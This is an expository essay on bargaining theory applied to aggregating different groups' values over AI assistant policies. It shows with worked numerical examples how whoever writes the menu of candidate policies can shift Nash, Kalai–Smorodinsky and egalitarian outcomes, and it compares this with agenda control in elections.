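# Agenda control in bargaining over AI behavior: how the menu of candidate policies shapes Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes

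## What is bargained over, and how do the three solutions choose?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones. Nash gave it its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), with wage talks, barter and trade between states in mind. The same mathematics applies when groups with different values have to share one AI system. Each group reports how much it values every candidate behavior, and a formula called a bargaining solution turns those valuations into a single outcome. Somebody first has to write the list of candidates, and that person has agenda control, which is influence over a collective decision through choosing which options the others consider, or in what form. How much influence the person has depends on the formula, and the usual ones are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

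### From policies to points

Suppose an assistant will answer health questions. One group of users wants full, frank answers. A second group worries about people who treat themselves on a chatbot's advice, and wants the assistant to send them to a clinician. The developer draws up a menu of three policies. A policy is any way for the system to behave, whether a response style, a written rule or a trained model.

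| Policy | Behavior | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Answers every health question directly and in detail | 10 | 0 |
| b | Declines and refers the user to a clinician | 0 | 10 |
| c | Gives general information and lists the signs that call for a clinician | 7 | 7 |

If the groups reach no agreement, the developer launches the assistant with health questions switched off. Both groups value this fallback, called the disagreement point in bargaining theory, at 0. So the first group finds constant referral no better than silence, and the second group thinks blunt answers do about as much harm as good.

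The numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent preferences among gambles. When the first group gives c a 7, it considers c exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of the fallback. The zero point and the unit are conventions. The table follows Nash in setting the fallback to zero.

In the procedure Kıbrıs (2008) describes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the analyst lists every possible agreement, works out what disagreement would bring, estimates each party's payoffs, and then keeps only the payoffs. Details about the clinicians are no longer needed. Policy a becomes the point (10,0), b becomes (0,10), c becomes (7,7), and the fallback is (0,0). The three policy points are those in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), multiplied by ten. In that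 paper, the bargainers are moral theories that one undecided person finds plausible.

Adopting a policy requires everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the fallback by refusing. Kıbrıs distinguishes two roles for the formulas. They can describe what tough negotiators would end up with, or they can tell an arbitrator how to choose fairly. Groups of users rarely hold a veto over an AI developer, so here the formulas have to serve the second role. An arbitrator must decide what counts as the fallback, which is easy to overlook. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, remarks that designers of reinforcement-learning systems have to specify it but usually leave it implicit. In the running example, the fallback stays at (0,0) whatever policies are on the menu.

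### Lotteries, free disposal, and the case of a single model

Suppose the developer may also choose between options at random. A fair coin toss between a and b gives each group an average utility of 5, which is the point (5,5). Changing the odds gives the other points on the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10), and randomizing between any other two options likewise gives the line between them. The feasible set is all the utility pairs that the groups can reach from the menu. Randomizing makes it convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With the fallback included, the running example's menu gives a kite with corners at (0,0), (10,0), (7,7) and (0,10).

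A lottery over policies could mean one draw before launch or a fresh draw for each conversation, and people might not accept either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that a donor who is torn between two causes and likes splitting the money would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum, although the Nash solution treats the two as equivalent when utility is proportional to money. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, concedes that bargainers might want to avoid lotteries whenever they can, but rules out that attitude by assumption, as the standard theory does.

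The theory usually also assumes free disposal, which means that if the groups can reach some point, they can also reach any point that is worse for one or both of them, down to the fallback. In practice, this means the developer can always make the assistant worse for one group without helping the other. Free disposal adds nothing to the kite, which already contains all such points, but it matters for lopsided menus. If only b and c are on the list, lotteries and the fallback alone cannot produce (7,0), but discarding the second group's benefit from c can (own calculation).

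Now suppose that a single model must ship and nobody may randomize. The feasible set shrinks to a few isolated points. Policy c still wins in the running example, because a and b each leave one group with nothing. But suppose the menu has only two policies, worth (8,3) and (3,8). With lotteries, all three solutions choose a coin toss, which gives (5.5,5.5). Without lotteries, the Nash products tie at 24, no policy gives the groups equal gains or equal fractions of their best result, and the worse-off group gets 3 either way (own calculation). Even with free disposal, the best point with equal gains would be (3,3), which wastes five units of one group's benefit. A tie-breaking rule has to decide, and the theory for convex sets does not supply one. Nash's proof that his solution is unique uses convexity to rule out such ties. A separate literature covers the non-convex case. The anthology *Bargaining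 and the Theory of Cooperative Games* includes John Conley and Simon Wilkie's 1991 extension of the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and Lin Zhou's 1997 treatment of Nash's theory.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, study a prediction model that several subpopulations must share. The players are the subpopulations, a group's utility is the negative of its average prediction error, and the fallback is a crude baseline such as predicting the mean for everybody. They prove that under certain conditions every efficient outcome of a lottery over models is also the outcome of some single model. The parametric version of the theorem requires the error measure to be convex in the model's parameters and the permitted parameter values to form a closed, bounded and convex set. Averaging the parameters of two models then gives a model whose error for each group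 is at most the average of the two original errors, which is the expected error from choosing between them by coin toss.

Linear regression meets those conditions, but a shortlist of three finished assistants does not, because the developer has nothing in between to offer. Han and colleagues also list models with more parameters than the data can determine as an open problem. Whether to allow lotteries therefore matters when the menu consists of ready-made policies.

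### The three formulas

The two groups' utilities are u₁ and u₂ at a feasible point and d₁ and d₂ at the fallback. The three solutions choose only among feasible points where neither group gets less than its fallback utility.

The **Nash solution** maximizes the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution**, from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, first needs the ideal point (m₁, m₂), which lists the best utility each group could attain if the other's wishes counted only up to its fallback. The ideal point itself is normally out of reach. The solution maximizes the smaller of two fractions:

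(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the farthest feasible point along the straight line from the fallback to the ideal point.

The **egalitarian solution**, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), maximizes the smaller of the raw gains, u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂, without dividing them. Its line starts at the fallback and rises at 45 degrees.

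In the running example, all three solutions choose c, which gives each group a gain of 7. The Nash product at c is 7 × 7 = 49. Mixing in a with probability t changes the gains to (7 + 3t, 7 − 7t), and their product, 49 − 28t − 21t², is below 49 for every positive t. Mixing in b has the same effect with the groups exchanged, and a coin toss between a and b gives a product of only 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is c because the ideal point is (10, 10), c gives each group 70% of its largest possible gain, and no lottery gives both groups more. The egalitarian solution is also c because (7, 7) is the highest point with equal gains (own calculations).

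The result is also fairly robust to changes in the bargainers' weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted Nash product, which raises each bargainer's gain to the power of that bargainer's weight, and c remains the choice for any weight on the first bargainer between 0.3 and 0.7.

The formulas can choose different outcomes when the feasible set is less even. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, asks how far apart the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes can be when each party's utility is scaled from 0 at the fallback to 1 at its best outcome. They are farthest apart on the set with corners (0,0), (1,0), (0.5,1) and (0,1). There the Nash solution is (0.5,1), which gives the second party its maximum, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party two thirds. Steinerberger suggests that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives no weight to the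 second party's advantage and that the Nash solution perhaps gives it too much.

### The axioms behind the formulas

Each formula follows from a short list of requirements, called axioms, so anyone who accepts all the axioms must also accept the formula.

Efficiency means that no feasible alternative would help one group without hurting the other. Symmetry requires that if a problem looks the same after the two groups swap places, they get equal utilities. These two conditions are enough to settle the running example. Swapping the groups turns a into b and b into a, and leaves c unchanged, so the outcome must lie on the diagonal, where the only efficient point is (7,7). The three solutions agree on this menu because it is symmetric, but adding or deleting policies can break that symmetry.

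A solution is scale invariant if the agreement stays the same when a group multiplies all its utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both scale invariant, because doubling one group's numbers doubles every Nash product and cancels out of the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions. (Garrido-Merchán's summary table mistakenly marks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as not scale invariant.) The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. If the first group doubles its numbers, so that a is worth (20,0) and c is worth (14,7), the egalitarian outcome moves from c to a lottery with a 10/17 chance of c and a 7/17 chance of b (own calculation), so the first group hurts itself by reporting larger numbers. The egalitarian solution therefore needs a common scale on which 7 for one group means as much as 7 for the other, and an error in that scale can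 change the outcome.

When two groups have the same largest possible gain, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky lines coincide and so do the outcomes. Han and colleagues used American census data on income to compare how much the best available model could improve on the baseline for each of two groups of workers. They tested 400 combinations of state, predictive feature and way of splitting the workers. The two possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases, and one was more than double the other in 26%. These income predictions don't directly measure how people value an assistant's manners, but they suggest that equal possible gains are a poor default assumption.

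Each solution also has its own axiom, which limits how the outcome can change when the feasible set changes but the fallback does not.

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), Nash's axiom: if some options disappear and the chosen outcome is still feasible, it stays chosen.
- *Individual monotonicity*, Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom: a group does not lose when the feasible set grows and the other group's best attainable utility is unchanged.
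- *Strong monotonicity*, the egalitarian axiom: no group loses when the feasible set grows in any way.

Nash's proof relies heavily on IIA, as the kite illustrates. The kite fits inside a larger triangle with corners (0,0), (14,0) and (0,14). The triangle is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry force the outcome (7,7). That point is also in the kite, so by IIA it remains the outcome when the triangle is cut back to the kite. For a lopsided set, Nash first rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product has equal coordinates, which scale invariance permits, and then argues in the same way. The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as Kıbrıs presents it, starts with a symmetric kite inside the feasible set, chosen so that each group's best attainable utility is the same as in the full set, and then adds the missing points. Individual monotonicity guarantees that neither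 group loses from the additions, and because the starting outcome was already efficient in the full set, neither can gain.

| Requirement | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | weak form only |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Nash's IIA | yes | no | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes |

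The "weak form" means that no alternative would help *both* groups. If the menu has a single policy worth (7,9), then with free disposal the highest point with equal gains is (7,7), which satisfies this condition even though it wastes two units of the second group's benefit. The usual fix is to settle ties in favor of the group that is next worst off, which restores (7,9). The egalitarian solution also satisfies IIA, because deleting options cannot create a higher point on the 45-degree line (own derivation). Unlike the Nash solution, it is neither scale invariant nor fully efficient.

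These results concern two groups. Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that with three or more, no solution can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity together. Han and colleagues follow later work that avoids this conflict by weakening the monotonicity axiom. The theory also assumes that utilities are known and honestly reported. But in Kıbrıs's example of a country negotiating its tariffs with the European Union under the Nash solution, each side does better by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is.

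### Three conditions with one name

The phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" stands for at least three different things, and they come apart over menus.

Nash's condition keeps the groups' preferences fixed and varies the menu. Kıbrıs calls it contraction independence, which is a better name because the condition is about shrinking the set of options.

Kenneth Arrow's condition, from the theory of voting, keeps the menu fixed and lets people's preferences change. It requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out the clash and add that writers on social choice call conditions like Nash's "contraction consistency". The Nash solution satisfies Nash's condition but violates Arrow's. Suppose two groups must choose between policies worth (8,3) and (4,5) to them. The products are 24 and 20, so the Nash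 solution picks the first policy. If the first group's value for that policy falls to 5, the products are 15 and 20, and the second policy wins, although both groups still rank the pair as before (own calculation). The outcome changes because bargaining solutions respond to how strongly people prefer things, while Arrow's condition allows only the order to count. De Clippel notes that Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues gave the name IIA to another axiom, in which the available agreements never change.

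R. Duncan Luce's 1959 condition on individual choice is that the odds of a person picking one option over another do not depend on what else is available. In reward learning, machine-learning researchers fit a numerical reward to people's comparisons of a model's answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options. Luce's condition gives odd results when options are near-duplicates. Suppose people pick b and c equally often, and someone adds a perfect copy of c. Under the condition, the odds between b and each version of c stay at one to one, so each of the three options gets a third of the choices. The share for b drops from a half to a third, although nobody thinks less of it.

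### Why an exact clone changes nothing

Bargaining solutions are immune to that particular trick. Call a policy a clone if every group values it exactly as it values another policy on the menu. Add to the running menu a policy c′ that differs from c only in phrasing and that both groups value at 7. Its point is (7,7), which is already there. The lotteries that include c′ reach nothing new, the kite keeps its shape, and the ideal point stays at (10,10). With the fallback still at (0,0), each formula has the same inputs as before and must return the same answer. Ten clones would make no more difference than one. (A fallback that the developer computes from the list, say as a random draw from it, would not be safe in this way.)

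Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use "clone independence" differently, to refer to copies of a bargainer. If one group splits into two identical halves that share its weight, the weighted Nash product does not change.

Cloned policies leave the outcome unchanged under welfarism, the assumption that two problems with the same feasible set of utilities and the same fallback have the same solution, even if they differ in substance. De Clippel thinks this is a poor starting assumption. He constructs five problems with identical feasible utilities and fallbacks, including a division of money between people with various attitudes to risk and a division of four apples and four bananas. One cannot tell from the utilities alone whether a smaller feasible set came from removing contracts or from an unrelated problem. He therefore states the axioms in terms of the agreements themselves and, with some additional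 axioms, recovers the Nash solution. Exact clones remain harmless in his version because one of those axioms says that if both bargainers are indifferent between two lotteries and one is a solution, so is the other.

That axiom also exposes a gap in the formulas, which select a utility point that several policies may share. Han and colleagues note the same for their prediction models, where the solution fixes each group's error rate but more than one model may achieve it. With c and c′ both on the menu, the bargaining solution returns (7,7) and leaves the developer free to ship whichever is cheaper to run, better for the company's reputation, or worse for some third group that took no part in the bargaining.

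## How much can the author of the menu achieve if nothing restrains them?

Suppose the developer of the health assistant sides with group 1 and has thought of another policy, e, under which the assistant answers in detail and closes by recommending a clinician. Group 1 values e at 9 and group 2 values it at 3. If the developer adds e to the menu of a, b and c, all three solutions still choose c, because neither e nor any lottery involving it beats c on the Nash product or gives both groups more than 7 (own calculation). So the developer removes a, b and c and submits e alone.

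With free disposal, the groups can now reach any point in the rectangle with corners (0,0), (9,0), (9,3) and (0,3). The Nash solution is e, at (9,3), where the Nash product is largest. This is also the ideal point, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is e too, and both groups get their largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution is (3,3), or (9,3) in its efficient refinement, which adds the tie-breaking fix (own calculations).

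The same happens with any policy x that every group prefers to the fallback. If the menu holds only x, every other reachable point is worse than x for at least one group and better for none, so any efficient formula must return x (own derivation). The axioms that separate the three solutions don't prevent this, because each compares the outcomes on two different menus and the developer has submitted only one.

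Under the Nash solution, the developer cannot list a alone, because a gives group 2 nothing beyond the fallback. The Nash product would then be zero everywhere, and the formula would not single out any point. A policy worth (9.9, 0.1) would work instead. The plain egalitarian solution limits the developer more, since it never gives one group a larger gain than the other. The most the developer can get for group 1 under it is 7, by leaving c on the list. The developer can still hurt both groups by listing e alone, which leads to (3,3), but delivering that outcome would mean deliberately making the assistant worse for group 1. A developer who finds that absurd will adopt the efficient refinement, which does not guarantee equal gains.

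Elections have the same weakness. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, call a voting system "voiced" if a candidate who runs alone always wins. They prove that under every voiced system, the person running the election can sometimes turn a candidate who is not the sole winner into the sole winner by deleting other candidates. In a two-candidate election, at least one candidate is not the sole winner, and deleting the other makes that candidate win.

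In an election for a post, though, people can see who wanted to stand. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) points out that the alternatives are much harder to identify when the question is how an AI system should behave. They could be all possible settings of a network's parameters, which nobody could survey, all possible responses to a prompt, or probability distributions over responses. In practice today, they are usually a few responses that people wrote or a model generated. An outsider therefore has no complete list against which to check the developer's menu for omissions.

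### One proposal against the fallback

A one-policy menu is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes such offers for public spending. In its model, an official called the agenda setter proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it by majority. If they reject it, a budget fixed by law takes effect. The setter knows what the voters want and wants to spend as much as possible.

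Suppose three voters would ideally spend 3, 5 and 8 million, and each dislikes a budget more the further it is from their ideal. An indifferent voter votes yes, and the setter needs two votes (own calculations).

| Fallback budget | Highest increase each voter would accept | Budget the setter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 10, 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 14 | 8 |
| 4 | none, 6, 12 | 6 |
| 5 | none, none, 11 | 5 (no increase passes) |

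If anyone could make proposals, the middle voter's preferred budget of 5 would win, because it beats every other budget in a majority vote. But only the setter can propose, so the middle voter cannot hold out for 5. The worse the fallback, the larger the budget the setter can get approved. With a fallback of zero, the voters approve 10, although all three would rather spend 8. Romer and Rosenthal find the same effect in an example about replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that every voter would prefer something cheaper. They warn that "zero-base" budgeting, in which a program's whole budget must be justified afresh, could raise spending for this reason.

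A bargaining solution is stricter than a majority vote because it cannot leave any group below its fallback. If all three voters had to agree, the setter facing a fallback of zero could get a budget of only 6. The first voter would still be no better off than with no budget. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the law sets the fallback, whereas an AI developer may be able to choose it.

### Votes in sequence

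Someone who controls a series of majority votes can achieve more than someone who makes one offer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank four policies as follows.

| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | W, X, Z, Y |
| 2 | Y, W, X, Z |
| 3 | Z, Y, W, X |

Suppose policy W is in force. The chair proposes Y, which groups 2 and 3 prefer to W. The chair then proposes Z, which beats Y with the votes of groups 1 and 3, and finally X, which beats Z with the votes of groups 1 and 2. The process ends at X, although every group prefers W to X (own example).

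McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are normal when policies vary along several dimensions and voters judge them by distance from an ideal point. Unless there is a policy that no majority would vote to replace, all policies belong to a single cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to voters with continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A sequence of two-way votes can then generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including policies that every voter likes less than the starting point.

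This result concerns which paths exist, and a chair might need a long and odd-looking agenda to follow one. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that outcomes move toward the center of the voters' ideal points much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

A setter who can keep making proposals can get her favorite outcome even when voters look ahead. In the example, group 2 could vote against Y, its own favorite, if it foresaw that the process would end at X. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters with this kind of foresight. The setter makes one proposal after another, each against whatever the earlier votes have left in force, and cannot commit in advance to later proposals. She still gets her favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default,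 if preferences meet a condition that the paper calls manipulability. This condition holds in rich policy spaces, such as those for dividing up resources. So the good fallback that protects Romer and Rosenthal's voters against a single offer does not protect voters against a setter who can make repeated offers.

Whoever writes a bargaining menu lacks this power as long as the groups settle everything in one round. The formula is applied to the whole menu at once, so there are no votes to put in order, and it cannot leave everyone worse off than at the fallback. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) lists what one must specify to predict the outcome of a controlled vote: what the setter and the voters want, the rules, whether the voters look ahead, and who knows what. When groups bargain with honestly reported utilities, the main thing left to specify is which changes to the menu the rules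 allow.

### Limited moves

Some of the three solutions resist agenda control better than others, but only when the developer's power over the menu is limited. A rule might require the menu to keep the current winner, or to include every policy that members of the public have proposed. The developer can still try smaller changes. Here, a policy counts as losing if the chosen outcome gives it no chance of being put into practice.

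| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete a losing policy | From the menu of a, b and c, the developer strikes b |
| Add a policy that will lose | The developer adds e, worth (9,3), to a, b and c |
| Add a policy that will win | The developer adds an improved version of c, worth (8,8) |
| Delete part of a winning lottery | From a menu of two policies worth (8,3) and (3,8), the developer strikes the second |

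Adding a winning policy isn't necessarily an abuse. The improved version of c helps both groups, and a developer who has found a better policy ought to list it. A new winner would be suspicious if it helped one group at the other's expense.

A rule that protects the winning policy from deletion is useful only if it protects every policy that has a chance in a winning lottery. When the coin toss between (8,3) and (3,8) wins, neither policy is the winner by itself, so a developer could delete (3,8) and claim to have followed a rule that protects "the winning policy". The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would then give group 1 its 8, because (8,3) would be the only policy left. This is consistent with Nash's IIA, which applies only while the chosen outcome remains feasible.

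### What a chair can do by adding and deleting candidates

Election theory describes exactly what such moves can achieve, beginning with *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987). The paper models a chair who knows every voter's preferences, expects them to vote honestly, and may add or delete candidates to make a favorite win.

Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the chair can change the winner by adding an option that loses. Suppose 55 users of the health assistant prefer c and 45 prefer b, so c wins. The chair then adds c′, a reworded c that 30 of the 55 like slightly better. Now b has 45 votes, c′ has 30 and c has 25, so b wins (own example). In bargaining, by contrast, adding an exact copy of an option does not change the outcome.

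Bartholdi and colleagues trace immunity to this kind of spoiler to a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires the winner from a set of candidates to win in every smaller set that still includes it. Nash's IIA is the bargaining counterpart. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state the condition more exactly, for elections in which a candidate has to win outright. In their version, which they call Unique-WARP, a candidate who is the unique winner among some candidates remains the unique winner among any subset of them that includes that candidate. Two guarantees follow for any voting system that satisfies it:

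- Adding other candidates cannot turn a candidate who is already listed, and is not the unique winner, into the unique winner.
- Deleting other candidates cannot stop the unique winner from being the unique winner.

The first guarantee follows from Unique-WARP. If a candidate wins outright after the chair has added others, Unique-WARP implies that the candidate still wins outright when the additions are removed, so the candidate was already winning before the chair acted. The second guarantee restates Unique-WARP. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also show that any voting system has either both guarantees or neither, because reversing an addition that makes a candidate win gives a deletion that makes the same candidate lose.

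Plurality voting fails the condition, but Condorcet voting and approval voting satisfy it. Condorcet voting elects the option that beats each of the others in a two-way majority vote, if there is one. In approval voting, people say yes or no to each option, and the one with the most yeses wins. The table gives the results from Bartholdi and colleagues and from Hemaspaandra and colleagues for the three systems. "Easy" and "hard" describe the computation the chair needs to tell whether control is possible.

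| The chair wants to | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a listed loser win by adding others | possible, hard | impossible | impossible |
| stop the winner by adding others | possible, hard | possible, easy | possible, easy |
| make a loser win by deleting others | possible, hard | possible, easy | possible, easy |
| stop the winner by deleting others | possible, hard | impossible | impossible |

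Even under systems that satisfy Unique-WARP, a chair can defeat the winner by adding a stronger option, or make a loser win by deleting the options that beat it. The guarantees for approval voting also depend on the model's assumption that people approve of the same options whatever else is on the ballot.

Condorcet voting has a further gap because sometimes no option wins, as with W, X, Y and Z above. If the chair deletes Y, W beats both X and Z and becomes the winner, even though Y was not winning. The second guarantee still holds because there was no winner to displace. The Nash solution avoids this gap when lotteries are allowed, because it always selects exactly one utility point. Without lotteries it can produce a tie, which the chair can break by deleting one of the tied policies.

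Bartholdi and colleagues thought that computational difficulty might protect plurality voting. Each spoiler the chair adds may take votes from the favorite as well as from the rival, so the chair has to find a combination that helps the favorite on balance. They show that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows. They also note that this protection concerns the worst cases among large elections, and that when there are few candidates the chair can try every combination. A developer with ten spare policies has 1,024 possible combinations to add (own calculation), which a laptop can check in a moment.

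The chair's perfect knowledge looks like a stronger assumption. Bartholdi and colleagues say they chose it to be conservative and do not claim it is realistic. *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) studies elections where nobody yet knows how the voters would rank the new candidates. But a developer who runs a bargaining formula has to collect each group's valuations anyway, and if they test draft policies on users before deciding which to list, they will know most of what the chair knows.

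## How does the Nash outcome move when policies are added or deleted?

Under the Nash solution, a developer who favors group 1 gains nothing by adding or removing policies that would lose. The developer benefits from adding a viable compromise that leans toward group 1, and then withholding one that treats the groups more evenly.

The protection comes from Nash's IIA axiom. Let T be a feasible set and S a smaller set inside it, and let f(T) and f(S) be their outcomes under the same fallback. IIA requires that

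if f(T) is in S, then f(S) = f(T).

In the running example, policy e, the detailed answer that closes by recommending a clinician, was worth (9,3), and adding it left the Nash outcome at c. Suppose the developer redrafts e so that the assistant also lists the warning signs, and the groups now value it at 10 and 5. With a, b, c and e on the menu, a lottery that picks e with probability t and c otherwise gives the groups 7 + 3t and 7 − 2t. The product of these values, 49 + 7t − 6t², peaks at t = 7/12. The Nash outcome is therefore a lottery with a 7/12 chance of e and a 5/12 chance of c, worth about (8.75, 5.83) (own calculation).

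### Nash's proof on the new menu

The new menu is lopsided, so Nash's proof has to begin by rescaling the utilities (own numbers).

1. Divide group 1's utilities by 8.75 and group 2's by 5.83, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1,1). Scale invariance permits this. Policy c is now worth (0.8, 1.2) and e about (1.14, 0.86), while a is worth (1.14, 0) and b (0, 1.71).
2. Draw the line on which the two utilities add up to 2. No feasible point lies beyond it. If one did, the developer could mix a little of it into (1,1) and get a product above 1, although 1 is the maximum. Policies c and e lie exactly on the line, and a and b lie below it.
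3. Enclose the feasible set in a large square that has one side on the line and is symmetric about the diagonal. By symmetry and efficiency, the outcome for the square is (1,1).
4. Cut the square back to the real feasible set. The point (1,1) is still there, so by IIA it is the outcome of the real problem too. Undoing the rescaling gives (8.75, 5.83).

The third step solves a hypothetical problem that includes many outcomes no policy on the menu can produce. Only the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) axiom lets us apply that solution to the developer's actual menu.

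Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, prove that a rule picking a single point from every convex set satisfies IIA exactly when it always picks the best point according to some fixed way of comparing points in pairs. The Nash solution compares points by the product of the players' gains, so adding or deleting policies changes which points are available but not how any two of them compare.

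### Deleting policies

If the developer deletes a policy that has zero probability in the winning lottery, the groups can still reach the old outcome and gain no new ones, so by IIA the Nash outcome does not change. In de Clippel's version of the axiom, a lottery that is a solution for one list of agreements is also a solution for any shorter list that still contains every agreement the lottery might select. His results also hold for finite lists, so the conclusion applies to menus of ready-made policies as long as lotteries over them are allowed.

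Deleting a from the original menu of a, b and c leaves the Nash outcome at c, which has a product of 49. The deletion lowers group 1's maximum payoff from 10 to 7, but the Nash solution does not depend on that maximum. Deleting b as well does not change the outcome.

With only a and b on the menu, the developer can't safely delete either policy. The Nash outcome is a coin toss between them, worth (5,5). If the developer deletes b, leaving only a, the Nash solution is undefined. As de Clippel points out, attitudes to risk don't affect the outcome on a menu like this one. Each group is comparing lotteries over just two results, getting its way or getting nothing, and always prefers the better odds. The strength of the groups' preferences starts to matter when the menu includes a policy in between.

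Withholding a compromise can therefore backfire. If the developer removes c from the original menu, the outcome falls from (7,7) to (5,5), and group 1 loses as much as group 2. But if the menu also includes e, removing c moves the outcome from (8.75, 5.83) to e, at (10,5) (own calculations). The developer gains from removing the even-handed compromise only when the menu also contains one that favors group 1. This is consistent with IIA because c had a 5/12 chance in the winning lottery.

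### Adding policies

The rule for additions follows from the rule for deletions, as it does in elections. If the groups could reach the new outcome without the added policy, deleting that policy would leave the outcome unchanged, so the new outcome must be the same as the old one. An added policy therefore either leaves the outcome unchanged or has a positive probability of being chosen in the new outcome (own derivation).

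Decoys, which are options listed to shift the choice between other options without being expected to win, therefore do not work under the Nash solution. Adding a policy can help b only if the new outcome also uses that policy. Under plurality voting, by contrast, adding a reworded copy of c could make b win.

The line in Nash's proof gives an exact test of whether a new policy will matter. If the present outcome gives the groups x₁ and x₂ above the fallback, and the new policy would give them p₁ and p₂, the outcome moves when

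p₁/x₁ + p₂/x₂ > 2.

One group's percentage gain from the switch must exceed the other group's percentage loss. The old version of e would have raised group 1's utility from 7 to 9, a gain of 29%, and cut group 2's from 7 to 3, a loss of 57%, so it failed the test. The new version raises group 1's utility by 43% and cuts group 2's by 29%, so it passes (own derivation and calculations).

Group 2 has reason to complain, because its utility has fallen from 7 to 5.83 even though the developer removed nothing and the ideal point is still (10,10). The Nash solution therefore violates individual monotonicity, the axiom Kalai and Smorodinsky used in place of IIA. *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) describes the failure in terms closer to menus, using an axiom called weak expansion independence. This axiom requires the old outcome to stand if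 the feasible set grows, the ideal point does not change and the old outcome is still efficient. Policy c is still efficient after the addition, because no lottery over a, b and e makes both groups as well off, but the outcome moves anyway. In the paper's comparison, the Nash solution satisfies both axioms about shrinking sets and neither axiom about growing ones.

Group 2's loss depends on e in an odd way. The table holds group 1's value for e at 10 and varies group 2's (own calculations).

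| Group 2's value for e | Chance of e in the lottery | Outcome with lotteries | Outcome without lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | (7, 7) | c, at (7, 7) |
| 4.5 | 23% | (7.70, 6.42) | c, at (7, 7) |
| 5 | 58% | (8.75, 5.83) | e, at (10, 5) |
| 5.4 | 100% | (10, 5.4) | e, at (10, 5.4) |
| 6 | 100% | (10, 6) | e, at (10, 6) |
| 7 | 100% | (10, 7) | e, at (10, 7) |

If the developer changes e so that group 2's value for it rises from 5 to 5.4, group 2's payoff falls from 5.83 to 5.4 because c drops out of the lottery. Group 2 would do better by understating how much it values e. If it valued e at 5 but reported 4, the outcome would go back to c.

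This makes agenda control hard to police under the Nash solution. A policy worth (10, 5.4) gives group 1 its best possible result and group 2 more than half of its best, so a developer might propose it in good faith. An auditor who looks only for hopeless or redundant policies will not object to it.

### How far can the other group fall?

The developer can lower group 2's gain only so far by adding policies. In units rescaled so that the Nash outcome gives each group 1, no feasible point gives either group more than 2, so each group gets at least half of its largest possible gain (own derivation). As long as b is on the menu and lotteries are allowed, group 2 therefore gets at least 5, whatever else the developer adds. With n groups, the same argument guarantees each group at least 1/n of its largest possible gain. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*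 calls this guarantee midpoint domination and notes that every standard solution provides it on triangular problems like the menu of a and b.

The guarantee depends on policies that may look irrelevant. Suppose the developer deletes b from the original menu, which changes nothing while c wins, and later adds a policy worth (20, 4.5). The new policy wins outright, and group 2 gets 4.5. If b had stayed on the menu, the outcome would have been about (18.2, 5), because b would have had a 1/11 chance in the lottery (own calculations). IIA implies that deleting an irrelevant policy leaves the current outcome unchanged, but that policy might have mattered after the next addition.

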